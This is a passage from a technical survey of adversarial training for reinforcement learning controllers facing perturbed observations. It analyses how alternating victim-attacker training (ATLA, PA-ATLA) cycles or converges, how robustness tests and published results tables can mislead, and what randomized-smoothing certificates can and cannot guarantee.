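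| Who has just moved | Victim | Attacker | Victim's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | trusts | tells the truth | 1 |
| Attacker | trusts | swaps | 0 |
| Victim | inverts | swaps | 1 |
| Attacker | inverts | tells the truth | 0 |
| Victim | trusts | tells the truth | 1 |

The last row repeats the first, so the cycle never ends. Yet a victim that ignores the observation and chooses its action by tossing a coin earns 1/2 whatever the attacker does.

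Two numbers describe the whole game. Let $d$ be the victim's probability of taking A when shown state 1, minus its probability of taking A when shown state 2. A trusting victim has $d=1$, an inverting one has $d=-1$, and one that ignores the observation has $d=0$. Let $m$ be the attacker's probability of telling the truth minus its probability of swapping, averaged over the two states. The victim's average reward is

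$$J = \tfrac12(1 + dm),$$

and the worst attacker leaves it with $\tfrac12(1-|d|)$. The best possible guarantee is therefore 1/2, at $d=0$. Exact best responses never produce it, because the best answer to any $m$ other than 0 is $d=1$ or $d=-1$, and the attacker's answers are just as extreme. Lemmas 1 and 2 hold at every turn, and both sides carry out their turns perfectly.

The same game shows why a victim may have no policy that is best from every starting state. The victim can guarantee 1 from state 1 by always taking A, or 1 from state 2 by always taking B, but no policy guarantees both.

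The guarantee depends only on how differently the victim responds to the two observations, and the smoothness regularizer penalizes that difference. A strong enough penalty would therefore solve this game without training against an attacker. This is peculiar to the example, where the observation is useless once the attacker can swap it.

### Small steps and entropy bonuses

ATLA does not compute perfect responses. Each side makes one PPO update per turn, and clipping keeps that update small. In the example, suppose each side takes a small gradient step of size $\eta$ on its own number:

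$$d \leftarrow d + \tfrac{\eta}{2}m, \qquad\text{then}\qquad m \leftarrow m - \tfrac{\eta}{2}d.$$

These updates leave the quantity $d^2+m^2+\tfrac{\eta}{2}dm$ unchanged, so the pair $(d,m)$ travels around the equilibrium at $(0,0)$ in a near-circle and never gets closer. If both sides updated simultaneously instead of in turn, the pair would spiral outwards. Small steps remove the violent swings but do not bring convergence. The tendency to circle comes from the game, although a real run will not follow this orbit exactly because PPO works on network weights and estimated advantages.

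If both sides receive an entropy bonus of weight $\tau$ for acting randomly, each update also pulls $d$ and $m$ towards zero, and the orbit becomes an inward spiral. With $\tau=0.01$, each loop near the centre is about 12 percent smaller than the one before.

The bonus also softens exact best responses, which become

$$d = \tanh\left(\frac{m}{2\tau}\right), \qquad m = -\tanh\left(\frac{d}{2\tau}\right).$$

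With $\tau=1$, alternating these from $d=1$ moves the victim to $-0.23$, then to 0.06, and then closer to zero. With $\tau=0.25$, the victim keeps swinging between about 0.96 and $-0.96$. In this game, exact turns converge only if $\tau$ is at least 0.5, but small enough steps converge with any positive bonus, so the two measures work best together. Most ATLA victims had an entropy bonus for exploration, which may also have steadied the alternation, though Zhang and colleagues did not measure this.

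The bonus lowers the victim's guarantee in games where the best policy is deterministic. If A were worth 3 in state 1, the victim could guarantee at most 1.5, by always taking A. With $\tau=0.5$ it would take A only 88 percent of the time, and its guarantee would drop to 1.38.

### What a flat reward curve can hide

Suppose the small-step orbit above has a radius of 0.5. The reward the victim earns against its current attacker then stays between 0.44 and 0.56. That would look flat on a noisy training plot, and someone might conclude that training had converged. Over the same loop, the reward the victim could guarantee against its worst attacker oscillates between 0.25 and 0.5. Stopping at the low point would give a victim half as robust as one saved a quarter of a loop earlier.

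A better measure of distance from equilibrium is how much the two sides could gain between them by responding perfectly:

$$\text{gap}(\pi,\nu) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi',\nu) - \min_{\nu'} J(\pi,\nu').$$

It is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else. In the example it equals $\tfrac12(|d|+|m|)$, so it stays well above zero throughout the orbit.

Convergence can be checked in small games. The solver that Kaplowitz and colleagues use keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of the game and stops when they are close enough. On their shortened version of Freeway, the final bounds were 0.816584 and 0.816861, so neither side could gain more than about 0.0003 by changing its strategy.

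Nobody can compute the gap exactly for a simulated robot, but additional training runs can estimate it. Zhang and colleagues thoroughly estimated the second term by training new attackers against the finished victim. Estimating the first term would require training a new victim against the final attacker, and they report no such run. Their tables also omit the victim's reward against the attacker it last trained with. If that reward were much higher than the reward under the new attackers, the training attacker must have been far from a best response when the run ended.

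### How steadily ATLA trained

Zhang and colleagues write that training with an attacker takes more steps than ordinary training but, on all four robots, "does reliably converge". Their appendix also contains checkpoints from the runs that produced their best victims, those with memory and the smoothness regularizer. They tested each checkpoint with no attack and under RS:

| Share of training completed | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
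|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, no attack | 3,440 | 1,161 | 3,013 | 3,569 | 3,291 |
| Hopper, RS | 716 | 631 | 1,089 | 3,181 | 2,244 |
| Walker2d, no attack | 989 | 3,506 | 2,203 | 3,803 | 3,842 |
| Walker2d, RS | 882 | 1,744 | 739 | 2,550 | 3,239 |
| HalfCheetah, no attack | 4,525 | 5,567 | 5,955 | 5,956 | 6,300 |
| HalfCheetah, RS | 3,986 | 3,986 | 4,911 | 4,571 | 4,806 |
| Ant, no attack | 2,634 | 4,532 | 5,007 | 5,127 | 5,393 |
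| Ant, RS | 216 | 1,903 | 3,040 | 3,040 | 4,136 |

They describe the overall trend as growing robustness, which is fair. Every victim ends training far more robust than at the first checkpoint, except on HalfCheetah, where it was already fairly robust. Convergence is much harder to see in these figures. On Hopper, the reward under RS triples between 60 and 80 percent of the run, then drops by 937 points by the end. That drop is more than seven times the uncertainty from testing on 50 episodes, though some of the drop could come from luck in fitting the RS attack to each checkpoint. On Walker2d, the reward under RS falls by more than half between 40 and 60 percent of the run before it recovers.

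The two drops look different. Walker2d's natural reward fell at the same time, so the policy had become worse at walking in general. On Hopper the natural reward hardly changed over the last fifth of training, so the victim lost robustness in particular, as a cycling victim would. One drop in one run is thin evidence for a cycle, and RS is not the attacker that the victim was training against. It is good evidence that the last checkpoint need not be the most robust, and that anyone running ATLA should save several and attack them all. (Two neighbouring pairs of RS entries, on HalfCheetah and Ant, are identical down to their standard deviations, which suggests a copying error in the table.)

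Whether the alternation converges reliably also depends on how much the results vary between runs. Zhang and colleagues reported the median of 21 victims, which is more honest than reporting the best but leaves the spread unknown. The standard deviations in their tables describe different episodes of one chosen victim, so a reader can't tell whether the other 20 performed similarly or several failed outright. Zhang and colleagues ranked the victims using only the random, critic, MAD and RS attacks, then ran the much stronger SA-RL attack on the selected victim alone, so that victim may not be the median under SA-RL.

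A method that works in half of its runs can still be useful to someone who needs one robust controller, because they can train several and keep the best. The computation required then includes the failed runs and the attacks needed to identify them.

### The sharp saddle point hypothesis

In 2025, Nakanishi and colleagues proposed a reason for alternation's poor results, after an off-policy version of it had scored below the plain smoothness regularizer on three of four robots. An equilibrium is a saddle point of $J$, like a mountain pass that is the highest point in one direction and the lowest in the other. They suggest that the saddle is sharp in these problems and that reaching it requires carefully balancing the learning speeds of the victim and the attacker.

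In the coin-toss game, sharpness means that a tiny change in one side's strategy can reverse the other's best response. The victim does best to invert everything the attacker tells it if the attacker is truthful slightly less than half the time, and to trust everything if it is truthful slightly more often than that. A victim that learns quickly therefore overshoots, while one that learns slowly is always responding to a strategy the attacker has already changed. Reddi and colleagues, whom Nakanishi and colleagues cite for the idea, call this a "knife-edge" response.

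The hypothesis is reasonable, but Nakanishi and colleagues did not test it. They did not measure how sharply either side's best response changes, or how far the final pairs were from equilibrium. In their own comparison, ATLA with PPO beat the regularizer-only PPO victim on three of the four robots. The saddle point is a property of the game, so its sharpness alone can't explain why alternation did well with one learning algorithm and badly with another. PPO's small steps may work better near a sharp saddle, or the off-policy victim may have learned poorly because much of its stored experience came from attackers that no longer existed.

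### Making the attacker less than perfectly rational

If sharp responses are the problem, one remedy is to smooth them. In a quantal response equilibrium, which the economists McKelvey and Palfrey proposed in 1995, each side chooses better actions more often but doesn't always choose the best one. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) says that this "bounded rationality" makes responses change smoothly and makes the equilibrium unique. This claim is about games in general, and the coin-toss game supports it. Without an entropy bonus, a victim that always takes A does as well as one that tosses a coin, but adding the bonus rules out everything except the coin toss.

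Reddi and colleagues turn this into a training method, quantal adversarial reinforcement learning (QARL), with the objective

$$\max_\pi \min_\nu\ J(\pi,\nu) + \beta\,\mathcal{H}(\pi) - \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\nu),$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy and $\alpha$ is the attacker's temperature. A very high $\alpha$ makes the attacker act at random, which leaves the victim with something close to an ordinary learning problem. As $\alpha$ falls to zero, the attacker becomes fully rational and the original game returns. QARL starts hot and cools the attacker only as fast as the victim can bear. It draws temperatures from a distribution and moves that distribution towards zero, subject to a limit on each move and a floor under the victim's average return.

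QARL was tested on 15 simulated control tasks with 10 seeds each. Averaged over the tasks, it scored 4.2 percent above a victim trained without an attacker, while ordinary alternation scored 5.7 percent below. In robustness tests that changed properties such as the robot's mass and friction, QARL scored 48.7 percent above the same baseline and ordinary alternation scored 10.1 percent above. A control experiment applied the same gradual schedule to the attacker's maximum force instead of its temperature. It scored 14.7 percent below the baseline on performance and 3.3 percent below on robustness, so starting with a weak attacker does not by itself explain QARL's success.

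In all these tasks the attacker applies forces to the robot, and both sides receive the true state. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), which has the one convergence proof here, doesn't involve altered observations either. Its attacker generates dangerous traffic situations instead. It proves that alternation converges to a unique equilibrium of the penalized game if a penalty keeps the attacker close to a reference distribution and every update is exact. The proof compares values state by state, which suits a driver that knows its state. An SA-MDP victim doesn't know its true state, and no real training run makes exact updates.

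Nakanishi and colleagues did test bounded rationality on altered observations. Their attacker chooses a report $\hat s$ with probability

$$\nu(\hat s|s) \propto p(\hat s|s)\,\exp\left(-V^\pi(s,\hat s)/\alpha\right),$$

where $p$ is uniform over the budget and $V^\pi(s,\hat s)$ is the value left to the victim if it is in $s$ and sees $\hat s$. More damaging reports are more likely, but none is certain. They prove that the values converge for a frozen victim, and that the victim's update does not make it worse against a frozen attacker. These are guarantees for the two halves of a turn, as Lemmas 1 and 2 were, and they do not cover the sequence of turns.

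This method's lowest reward under attack was higher than that of off-policy alternation on three of the four robots, for example 3,584 against 1,823 on HalfCheetah. That is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a softer attacker, because the method also derives its attacker from the victim's own critic instead of training one by reinforcement learning. A second version puts extra weight on the worst report it can find and spreads the remaining weight evenly. It did better than the smooth version on HalfCheetah and Hopper but worse on Walker2d and Ant, so the form of the softening does not seem to have a consistent effect.

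### Training against several attackers

The cycle in the coin-toss game depends on the victim forgetting its defence against the truthful attacker when it learns to beat the swapping one. Keeping old attackers and training against all of them can prevent this, depending on how the attacker is chosen for each episode. If one of the two is chosen at random, the observation carries no information on average and every victim earns 1/2. Training then does not push a trusting victim to change, although its guaranteed reward is still zero. If training always uses whichever attacker is currently worse for the victim, the victim's reward is $\tfrac12(1-|d|)$, and improving it leads to $d=0$.

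ATLA and PA-ATLA both keep a single attacker, so their results don't show how well a pool of attackers would work, including whether it would remove drops like the one on Hopper. Each extra attacker would also need its own simulated experience. Kaplowitz and colleagues mention related work from 2024 in which Liang and co-authors approximately solved for equilibria in games where an attacker's changes are linked from one step to the next.

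### Leaving part of the reward within reach

Alternation can also stall because the attacker is too strong. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a narrow bridge that the victim has to cross. If the attacker scrambles the victim's observations there, the victim cannot get across however much it trains, and it stops receiving any reward to learn from. Where a detour exists, the victim can learn something useful from the same attack. They conclude that the right attack strength depends on where the victim is.

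Their attacks must leave a well-adapted victim able to earn its best return under the worst attack, plus a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between that and its best return without an attack. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the temperature above.) If those returns from some state are 1,000 and 5,000, then $\alpha=0.6$ requires that the victim could still earn 3,400. In practice, a critic learns to predict the return for each size of attack, using a copy of the victim that lags slightly behind it. At every step the method tries 40 sizes, finds the largest that keeps the required fraction, and draws the actual size at random on a scale set by that limit.

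Schott and colleagues tested the method only on altered observations. They fine-tuned a trained HalfCheetah victim for 30 million steps, with three seeds per setting. Victims trained at one fixed attack size withstood attacks of that size but did much worse against other sizes. Drawing the size at random gave broader protection, and the adaptive method with $\alpha=0.6$ did better still at every size tested and with no attack. They tested only one robot and took the direction of each alteration from a critic's gradient, as in the critic attack, so it is unknown whether the method would stabilize training with a learned attacker such as SA-RL.

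This kind of stability can also be misleading. In the coin-toss game, a trusting victim earns 1 with no attack and 0 under a full swap. If the lagging copy is also trusting, $\alpha=0.6$ lets the attacker swap at most 40 percent of the time. The victim's best response is still to trust, so training immediately settles on a victim whose worst-case reward is 0. The attacker can swap often enough to give the victim a reason to change only if $\alpha$ is below 0.5. Schott and colleagues note more generally that when $\alpha$ is above 0.5, reward without an attack counts for more than reward in the worst case.

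## Testing a trained victim

What matters about a finished victim $\pi$ is its average reward under the worst attacker within the budget. Nobody can compute that for a simulated robot. A tester can only try some attackers $\nu_1, \ldots, \nu_n$ and keep the lowest average:

$$\min_{\nu} J(\pi,\nu) \le \min_i J(\pi,\nu_i).$$

The right-hand side is an upper bound on the worst case, so adding an attacker to the test can lower it but never raise it. A low score therefore shows that the victim is weak, but a high score may come from either a strong victim or poor attackers, and a less thorough test can make a victim look more robust. Comparing two victims requires tests that come about equally close to the worst case. Otherwise, a victim that keeps a reward of 3,000 may be no more robust than one that keeps 2,000.

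### Why the training attacker is not enough

An ATLA run produces a trained attacker, which can be reused to test the victim with no further training. Doing well against this attacker is only weak evidence of robustness, because the victim spent the whole run learning to beat it. In the coin-toss game, a victim that inverts every report earns the full reward against the swapping attacker it trained with, but nothing against an attacker that leaves the reports unchanged.

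The leftover attacker was also trained mostly against earlier versions of the victim, and with one update per turn it has barely begun to adapt to the final version. A new attacker trained against the frozen victim has a fixed target, as Lemma 1 requires.

### The procedure

The tests that Zhang and colleagues and Sun and colleagues ran on the robots combine into the following order of work:

1. Freeze the victim, switch off its random action sampling, fix the budget and measure the natural reward.
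2. Run the hand-designed attacks: random noise, the critic attack, MAD, RS and, if wanted, snooping. RS has settings of its own, and Zhang and colleagues fitted 30 versions of its value function to each victim.
3. Train new SA-RL attackers from scratch over a grid of settings. Zhang and colleagues varied the learning rates of the attacker's two networks, its entropy bonus, and whether the learning rates shrank during training. This produced 100 to 200 attackers per victim.
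4. Train new PA-AD attackers in the same way. Sun and colleagues trained 50 per victim and included PPO's clip width in the grid.
5. If the victim has a memory, give the learned attackers one too.
6. Report the lowest average that any attacker produced, with its spread over episodes and the number of attackers tried.

The test still includes hand-designed attacks because learned attackers are imperfectly trained, as the LSTM victims' results showed. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) reports a defended Hopper victim that kept a reward of 2,977 under SA-RL and 3,232 under PA-AD, but only 1,990 under the hand-designed RS attack. The SA-RL attacker must therefore have fallen short of the worst case by at least 987 points. A tester who sees a hand-designed attack lower the reward by that much more than the learned ones should train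 better attackers.

Step 5 follows from the size of the search. A memoryless attacker is a special case of a recurrent one, so the strongest recurrent attacker is at least as damaging as the strongest memoryless one. But recurrent networks are harder to train, so it makes sense to try both kinds and keep the victim's lower score.

### What the grid of settings finds

The 216-setting comparison on Walker2d gives an idea of how many attackers a test needs. Only one SA-RL attacker brought the ordinary PPO victim's reward below 2,000, and most left it above 4,000. About a fifth of the PA-AD attackers brought it below 2,000, and half of those brought it below 1,000.

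Suppose a tester picks settings from this grid at random. Training 50 SA-RL attackers would give the tester a 23 percent chance of trying the one good setting, and training 100 would give a 46 percent chance. Training ten PA-AD attackers would give about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one that brings the reward below 2,000. A tester who trained a single SA-RL attacker would probably report a reward above 4,000 for this victim. In another of Sun and colleagues' tests, PA-AD reduced the same victim's reward to 795, so its worst case is no higher than that.

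Real testers search near settings that have worked before, so their odds are better than random choice would give. The experiment also covers only one undefended victim on one robot, but it still makes a published score based on a handful of SA-RL attackers hard to trust.

### How results tables can mislead

**Averaging across attacks.** Sun and colleagues mark the victim with the highest average reward over five attacks as the most robust. On Ant, SA-PPO averages 2,855, although the PA-AD attack reduces its reward to −1,296. An attacker who can choose the method will choose PA-AD, and SA-PPO's good results under random noise will not protect it.

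The average can also rank two victims in the opposite order from the lowest score. On Walker2d, SA-PPO has a higher average than the ATLA victim (3,259 against 3,178) but a lower minimum (1,042 against 1,224). The average also depends on which attacks the tester includes, since adding another weak one raises it without changing the victim. Sun and colleagues average over five attacks in their main comparison but over three in their tests of shorter training, so the two sets of averages are not comparable.

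**Choosing the victim with weak attacks.** Zhang and colleagues picked each median victim by its results under four attacks weaker than SA-RL. This saves a lot of computation, but the 21 victims might rank quite differently under SA-RL.

The paper doesn't report SA-RL scores for the other 20 victims, but a comparison between training methods shows that SA-RL can rank victims very differently from the four ranking attacks. On HalfCheetah, the lowest reward under those four attacks is 2,899 for the LSTM victim with ordinary PPO training and 2,170 for the feedforward ATLA victim. Adding SA-RL lowers the LSTM victim's worst score to −886 and leaves the ATLA victim's unchanged, which reverses their order. Running a small grid of learned attackers on every victim would be a better basis for choosing the median.

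**Unequal effort.** Zhang and colleagues did not use the same grid for every victim. Against ATLA victims, the test attackers' learning rates ranged from 0.3 to 3 times those of the attacker used in training. Against other victims, they ranged from 0.3 to 3 times the victim's own. On Ant, the feedforward ATLA victim's training attacker had a policy learning rate a fifth of the victim's, so the search against ATLA covered rates about five times lower than the search against SA-PPO. If attackers learn poorly at such low rates, ATLA had the easier test. (It still lost to SA-PPO on Ant by a wide margin, so the ranking there is safe.)

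A similar doubt applies to Sun and colleagues' comparison. They describe a grid search for PA-AD, but for SA-RL they write that the attacker used the best settings for ordinary PPO. Their SA-RL scores for the ATLA victims match those Zhang and colleagues obtained using 100 to 200 attackers. The PA-ATLA victims may therefore have been tested with a much smaller SA-RL search.

**Too few episodes.** The figure after the ± sign in these papers is the standard deviation of single episodes. The uncertainty of the average is that figure divided by the square root of the number of episodes. For two victims whose episodes each have a standard deviation of 800, which is common under attack, the uncertainty of the difference between their averages is

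$$800\sqrt{2/n}.$$

The standard error of the difference is 253 points with 20 episodes, 160 with 50 and 36 with 1,000. By the usual rule of two standard errors, 50 episodes are too few to detect a difference smaller than about 320 points, and many of the published gaps on Hopper are smaller than that.

A large spread can also mean that few episodes score near the average. The feedforward ATLA victim on HalfCheetah averaged 2,170 under RS with a standard deviation of 2,097, so it probably performed almost normally in some episodes and very poorly in others. The share of episodes that fall below an acceptable reward would be more useful for deciding whether the robot is safe.

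Reporting the lowest of many noisy averages makes the victim look worse than it is. Suppose 200 attackers are equally strong and the tester runs each for 50 episodes, with a standard deviation of 800 points per episode. Each average is then uncertain by about 113 points, and the lowest of the 200 will typically be about 310 points too low by chance. With 1,000 episodes per attacker, this bias shrinks to about 70 points. Another solution, which needs fewer episodes, is to pick the strongest attacker on one set of episodes and report its average on a fresh set. The selection doesn't bias that average, so its expected value is again an upper bound on the victim's worst-case score.

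### Certified lower bounds

A certificate is a lower bound on the victim's reward that provably holds against any attacker within a stated budget. It can therefore show that a victim is safe, which no number of attacks can do. The victim's true worst-case reward lies between the certificate and the lowest reward measured under attack.

The bound behind the smoothness regularizer is in principle a certificate of this kind, since it limits how much the worst attacker can reduce the victim's reward. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) found in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* that the bound's constant was wrong and replaced it with $2\max|R|/(1-\gamma)^2$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this is 20,000 times the largest single reward, slightly more than before, so the corrected bound is no more useful for robots than the original. It is useless for a deterministic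 victim, because the total variation distance between the victim's action distributions is 1 whenever an altered observation changes the action at all.

Most work on certified rewards adds random noise to the observation deliberately. The smoothed victim is

$$\tilde\pi(s) = \pi(s+\Delta), \qquad \Delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

If the noise is large compared with the attacker's change $\delta$, the victim receives nearly the same distribution of observations with or without the attack. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, give the total variation distance between the two distributions as

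$$D_{\text{TV}} = 2\Phi\left(\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{2\sigma}\right) - 1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $\|\delta\|_2$ is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change.

For example, if $\sigma = 0.2$ and the change has length 0.2, the distance is 0.38. If an episode's total reward always lies between 0 and 100, the attack can lower the average by at most 38. A smoothed victim that averages 90 without an attack is therefore guaranteed to average at least 52 under attack. If the change is four times as large, the distance is 0.95, and the victim is no longer guaranteed an average above 0.

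This simple calculation ignores how the rewards are distributed between 0 and 100. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) describes a way to use that information. For a chosen reward level, the tester estimates the probability $p$ that the smoothed victim exceeds it without an attack. Under an attack with total budget $\tau$, the probability is still at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \tau/\sigma\right).$$

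If $p$ is 0.9 and $\tau = \sigma$, the victim still exceeds that reward level at least 61 percent of the time, whereas the total variation distance alone guarantees only 52 percent. Adding up these probabilities over all reward levels gives a lower bound on the average reward.

Li and colleagues instead search for the worst distribution of whole episodes within a fixed distance of the unattacked one. That problem has infinitely many unknowns, but its dual (an equivalent problem built from the constraints) has only two. They fit these two unknowns on a small sample of episodes, then use a larger sample to compute a bound that holds with 99 percent confidence, which leaves a 1 percent chance that the sampled episodes were misleadingly good.

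They certify a risk-sensitive measure of the total reward $R$,

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right] \approx \mathbb{E}[R] + \frac{\beta}{2}\text{Var}[R], \qquad \beta < 0,$$

which penalizes a victim whose reward varies a lot. As $\beta$ approaches zero it becomes the ordinary average. Training with some risk aversion generally raised the certified bounds, including the bounds on the ordinary average. On Lunar Lander, a small spacecraft-landing task, the bounds improved as the training value of $\beta$ went from −0.3 to −0.7 and fell again at −0.8.

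A machine-maintenance problem suggests why. The victim reads a wear level between 0 and 10 and repairs the machine once the reading passes a threshold. A risk-averse victim sets the threshold lower, so a slightly false reading is less likely to delay a repair until the machine fails. Too much risk aversion makes it repair a healthy machine repeatedly. This training used no learned attacker, so risk aversion is a different way to find a safer policy, like taking the wider bridge in the traveller example.

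### How far the certificates reach

These guarantees apply only to the smoothed victim, which must act on noisy observations even when nobody attacks. Li and colleagues tested theirs on Lunar Lander, CartPole and the maintenance problem, which all have a small set of possible actions. Some of their budgets look too large for the noise. On Lunar Lander, $\sigma$ was 0.05 and the budgets went up to 1, but a change of 0.2 already puts the total variation distance at 0.95.

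The derivation assumes that the attacker alters only the first observation. Protection against an attacker who acts throughout the episode therefore depends on a cited 2021 proof by Kumar and co-authors that an attacker who spreads a fixed total budget over an episode can be reduced to one who uses it all at the first step.

The greatest obstacle for the robots is the budget itself. Both papers limit the total change over the whole episode, while the usual robot tests limit each number at each step. On Hopper, an attacker who changes all 11 numbers by 0.075 for 1,000 steps makes a total change of length

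$$0.075\sqrt{11 \times 1000} \approx 7.9.$$

On Ant, where each observation has 111 numbers and the budget is 0.15, the length is about 50. To keep the total variation distance at 0.38 on Hopper, $\sigma$ would have to be 7.9, roughly eight times the typical spread of a joint reading. With that much noise, the victim would get almost no useful information from its sensors.

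## Does robustness carry over to other attackers?

No useful certificate yet exists for the robot tasks, so the evidence about ATLA and PA-ATLA victims comes from attacking them. Attackers of the kind a victim trained with are a fairly mild test, and held-out attackers, which are of a kind not used in training, are a harder one.

SA-RL can serve as the held-out attacker for a PA-ATLA victim, and PA-AD for an ATLA victim. But both attackers choose observations from the same box around the true state, and they would do equal damage if perfectly trained. If a victim withstands SA-RL but fails under PA-AD, PA-AD has found permitted observations that the SA-RL attackers missed in both training and testing.

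### The first transfer test

Sun and colleagues ran this test in the paper that introduced PA-ATLA, comparing their own victims with SA-PPO and the strongest version of ATLA. The table gives average rewards over 50 episodes.

| Task | SA-PPO under SA-RL | SA-PPO under PA-AD | ATLA under SA-RL | ATLA under PA-AD | PA-ATLA under SA-RL | PA-ATLA under PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,076 | 856 | 1,772 | 1,232 | 1,529 | 2,521 |
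| Walker2d | 2,908 | 1,042 | 3,663 | 1,224 | 3,450 | 2,248 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,028 | 2,512 | 5,058 | 2,576 | 4,872 | 3,840 |
| Ant | 2,511 | −1,296 | 3,765 | 220 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

Each alternating method does better than the other under the attack it trained with, but PA-ATLA's margins are much larger. ATLA leads under SA-RL by 71 to 243 points, roughly two standard errors on each robot. PA-ATLA leads under PA-AD by 1,024 to 2,766 points, far more than chance variation in the test episodes could explain. PA-ATLA's lowest reward under attack is therefore higher than ATLA's on all four robots, although on Hopper it is only 1,529 against 1,232.

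Sun and colleagues attribute the pattern to the victim adapting to the specific type of attacker it meets in training. They also say that PA-ATLA does significantly better than ATLA against hand-designed attacks. Its leads under random noise and MAD are only 51 to 331 points, about the same as its leads of 110 to 336 points with no attack. RS gives better evidence because it does more damage and neither victim trained against it. Under RS, PA-ATLA earned 758 more points than ATLA on Hopper, 727 more on Walker2d and 420 more on HalfCheetah, and the two tied on Ant.

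### How much of the gap is adaptation

SA-PPO trains without a learned attacker, so it could not have adapted to either SA-RL or PA-AD. This makes its scores a baseline for how much stronger PA-AD is than SA-RL. On Ant, switching from SA-RL to PA-AD lowers SA-PPO's score by 3,807 points and ATLA's by 3,545. ATLA's drop is no larger than SA-PPO's, so its size alone is not evidence that ATLA adapted to SA-RL. On HalfCheetah, the same switch lowers SA-PPO's score by only 516 points but ATLA's by 2,482, which suggests that much of ATLA's robustness there was specific to SA-RL.

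PA-AD's greater strength also helps explain the unequal margins. A PA-ATLA victim that has learned to withstand the stronger attack gets much of its protection against the weaker one for free. Hopper is the exception. The PA-ATLA victim earned 992 points less under SA-RL than under PA-AD, while the neutral victim earned more under SA-RL, so PA-ATLA victims can adapt to their training attacker too. (Sun and colleagues may also have searched less thoroughly for SA-RL attackers against PA-ATLA, in which case its SA-RL scores are too high.)

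Shorter training runs also suggest adaptation. Sun and colleagues trained both kinds of victim again, for 2 million steps instead of 5 million on the three smaller robots and 5 million instead of 10 million on Ant. The table shows how many points the longer training added.

| Task | ATLA under SA-RL | ATLA under PA-AD | PA-ATLA under SA-RL | PA-ATLA under PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 600 | 755 | 410 | 1,497 |
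| Walker2d | 1,493 | 708 | 1,118 | 1,176 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,565 | 1,720 | 1,543 | 2,170 |
| Ant | 1,557 | 238 | 1,009 | 583 |

On Ant, the extra training against SA-RL made the ATLA victim far more robust to SA-RL but hardly more robust to PA-AD. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, the improvement carried over in full to PA-AD. The large gap between the two attacks on HalfCheetah already existed after 2 million steps, so if adaptation caused it, the adaptation happened early.

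After the shorter runs, PA-ATLA's Ant victim also scored higher than ATLA's under SA-RL (2,685 versus 2,208), so training against PA-AD protected it from SA-RL better than training against SA-RL itself. This fits with PA-AD's lead over SA-RL early in training.

### Whether the victims had the same network

The comparison isolates the effect of the training attacker only if the two victims were otherwise alike, and Sun and colleagues don't make clear whether they were. In a footnote, they identify the ATLA victims as those with an LSTM and the regularizer. But in the appendix, they say that the robot victims used PPO's original fully connected network, and they describe alternating training without mentioning an LSTM or the regularizer.

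Taken literally, this means that PA-ATLA won without two components that had greatly improved ATLA. That would be remarkable, because a feedforward ATLA victim without the regularizer kept a reward of only 33 on Ant, even before anyone attacked it with PA-AD.

However, the remark about the network may describe only the ordinary PPO victims. Under MAD, which exploits jagged networks, the PA-ATLA victim on Ant earned 5,328, compared with 5,240 for the ATLA victim with the regularizer and 1,891 for the feedforward ATLA victim without it. PA-ATLA's score seems to come from the regularizer, although PA-AD behaves much like MAD early in training and could have smoothed the network by itself. Nakanishi and colleagues, who later retrained PA-ATLA with the original code, list it with the regularizer on all four robots. Both victims probably had the regularizer, but it is uncertain whether both had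 a memory.

### PA-ATLA on an Atari game

Sun and colleagues also applied PA-ATLA to BankHeist, an Atari game in which the victim sees images. The victims trained with A2C, an actor-critic algorithm. Each faced attacks at budgets of 1/255 and 3/255, which are one and three steps of brightness in an ordinary image. Two of the baselines trained against hand-designed attacks, MAD and MinBest; MinBest lowers the probability of the victim's preferred action. PA-AD lowered every victim's reward the most, as its columns show.

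| Victim | No attack | PA-AD at 1/255 | PA-AD at 3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary A2C | 1,228 | 436 | 284 |
| Trained against MAD | 743 | 529 | 403 |
| Trained against MinBest | 948 | 704 | 521 |
| Smoothness regularizer | 1,029 | 836 | 644 |
| PA-ATLA | 1,076 | 862 | 757 |

Under PA-AD, PA-ATLA leads the regularizer by 26 points at the smaller budget, which is within the uncertainty from 50 episodes, and by 113 points at the larger, which is about four standard errors. But PA-ATLA trained with PA-AD, which favours it in this test. Under MinBest, which neither trained with, PA-ATLA leads by 55 points at the smaller budget and 56 at the larger. Under SA-RL the two are practically equal, though SA-RL did little damage to either.

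This is a useful result for a task with images, where SA-RL is too weak to be a good training attacker. The table covers only one game, and it has no ATLA victim, so it cannot show whether PA-ATLA transfers better than ATLA here.

Published scores for other BankHeist victims are not directly comparable. A DQN victim with a smoothness regularizer kept its entire reward of 1,237 under PA-AD at 1/255, but it played a simplified version of the game, with one frame at a time instead of four and 6 actions instead of 18, which makes robust training easier.

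### The 2025 comparison

In 2025, Nakanishi and colleagues retested the same methods on the four robots. They used the original code to train eight victims for each method and robot, and attacked the median one at the usual budgets. The hand-designed attacks were random noise, MAD, the critic attack and RS. For SA-RL and PA-AD, they did about 70 training runs with PPO and four with SAC. Every victim faced the same number of attackers, which removes one problem with the earlier tests. But each average covers only 20 episodes, so it is less precise.

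The paper proposes a rival method, which gave Nakanishi and colleagues less reason to get the best out of the older ones. It gave them no obvious reason to favour one older method over another, so their ranking of SA-PPO, ATLA and PA-ATLA deserves more trust than the distance between these and the new method. The lowest attacked rewards were:

| Task | Ordinary PPO | SA-PPO | ATLA | PA-ATLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
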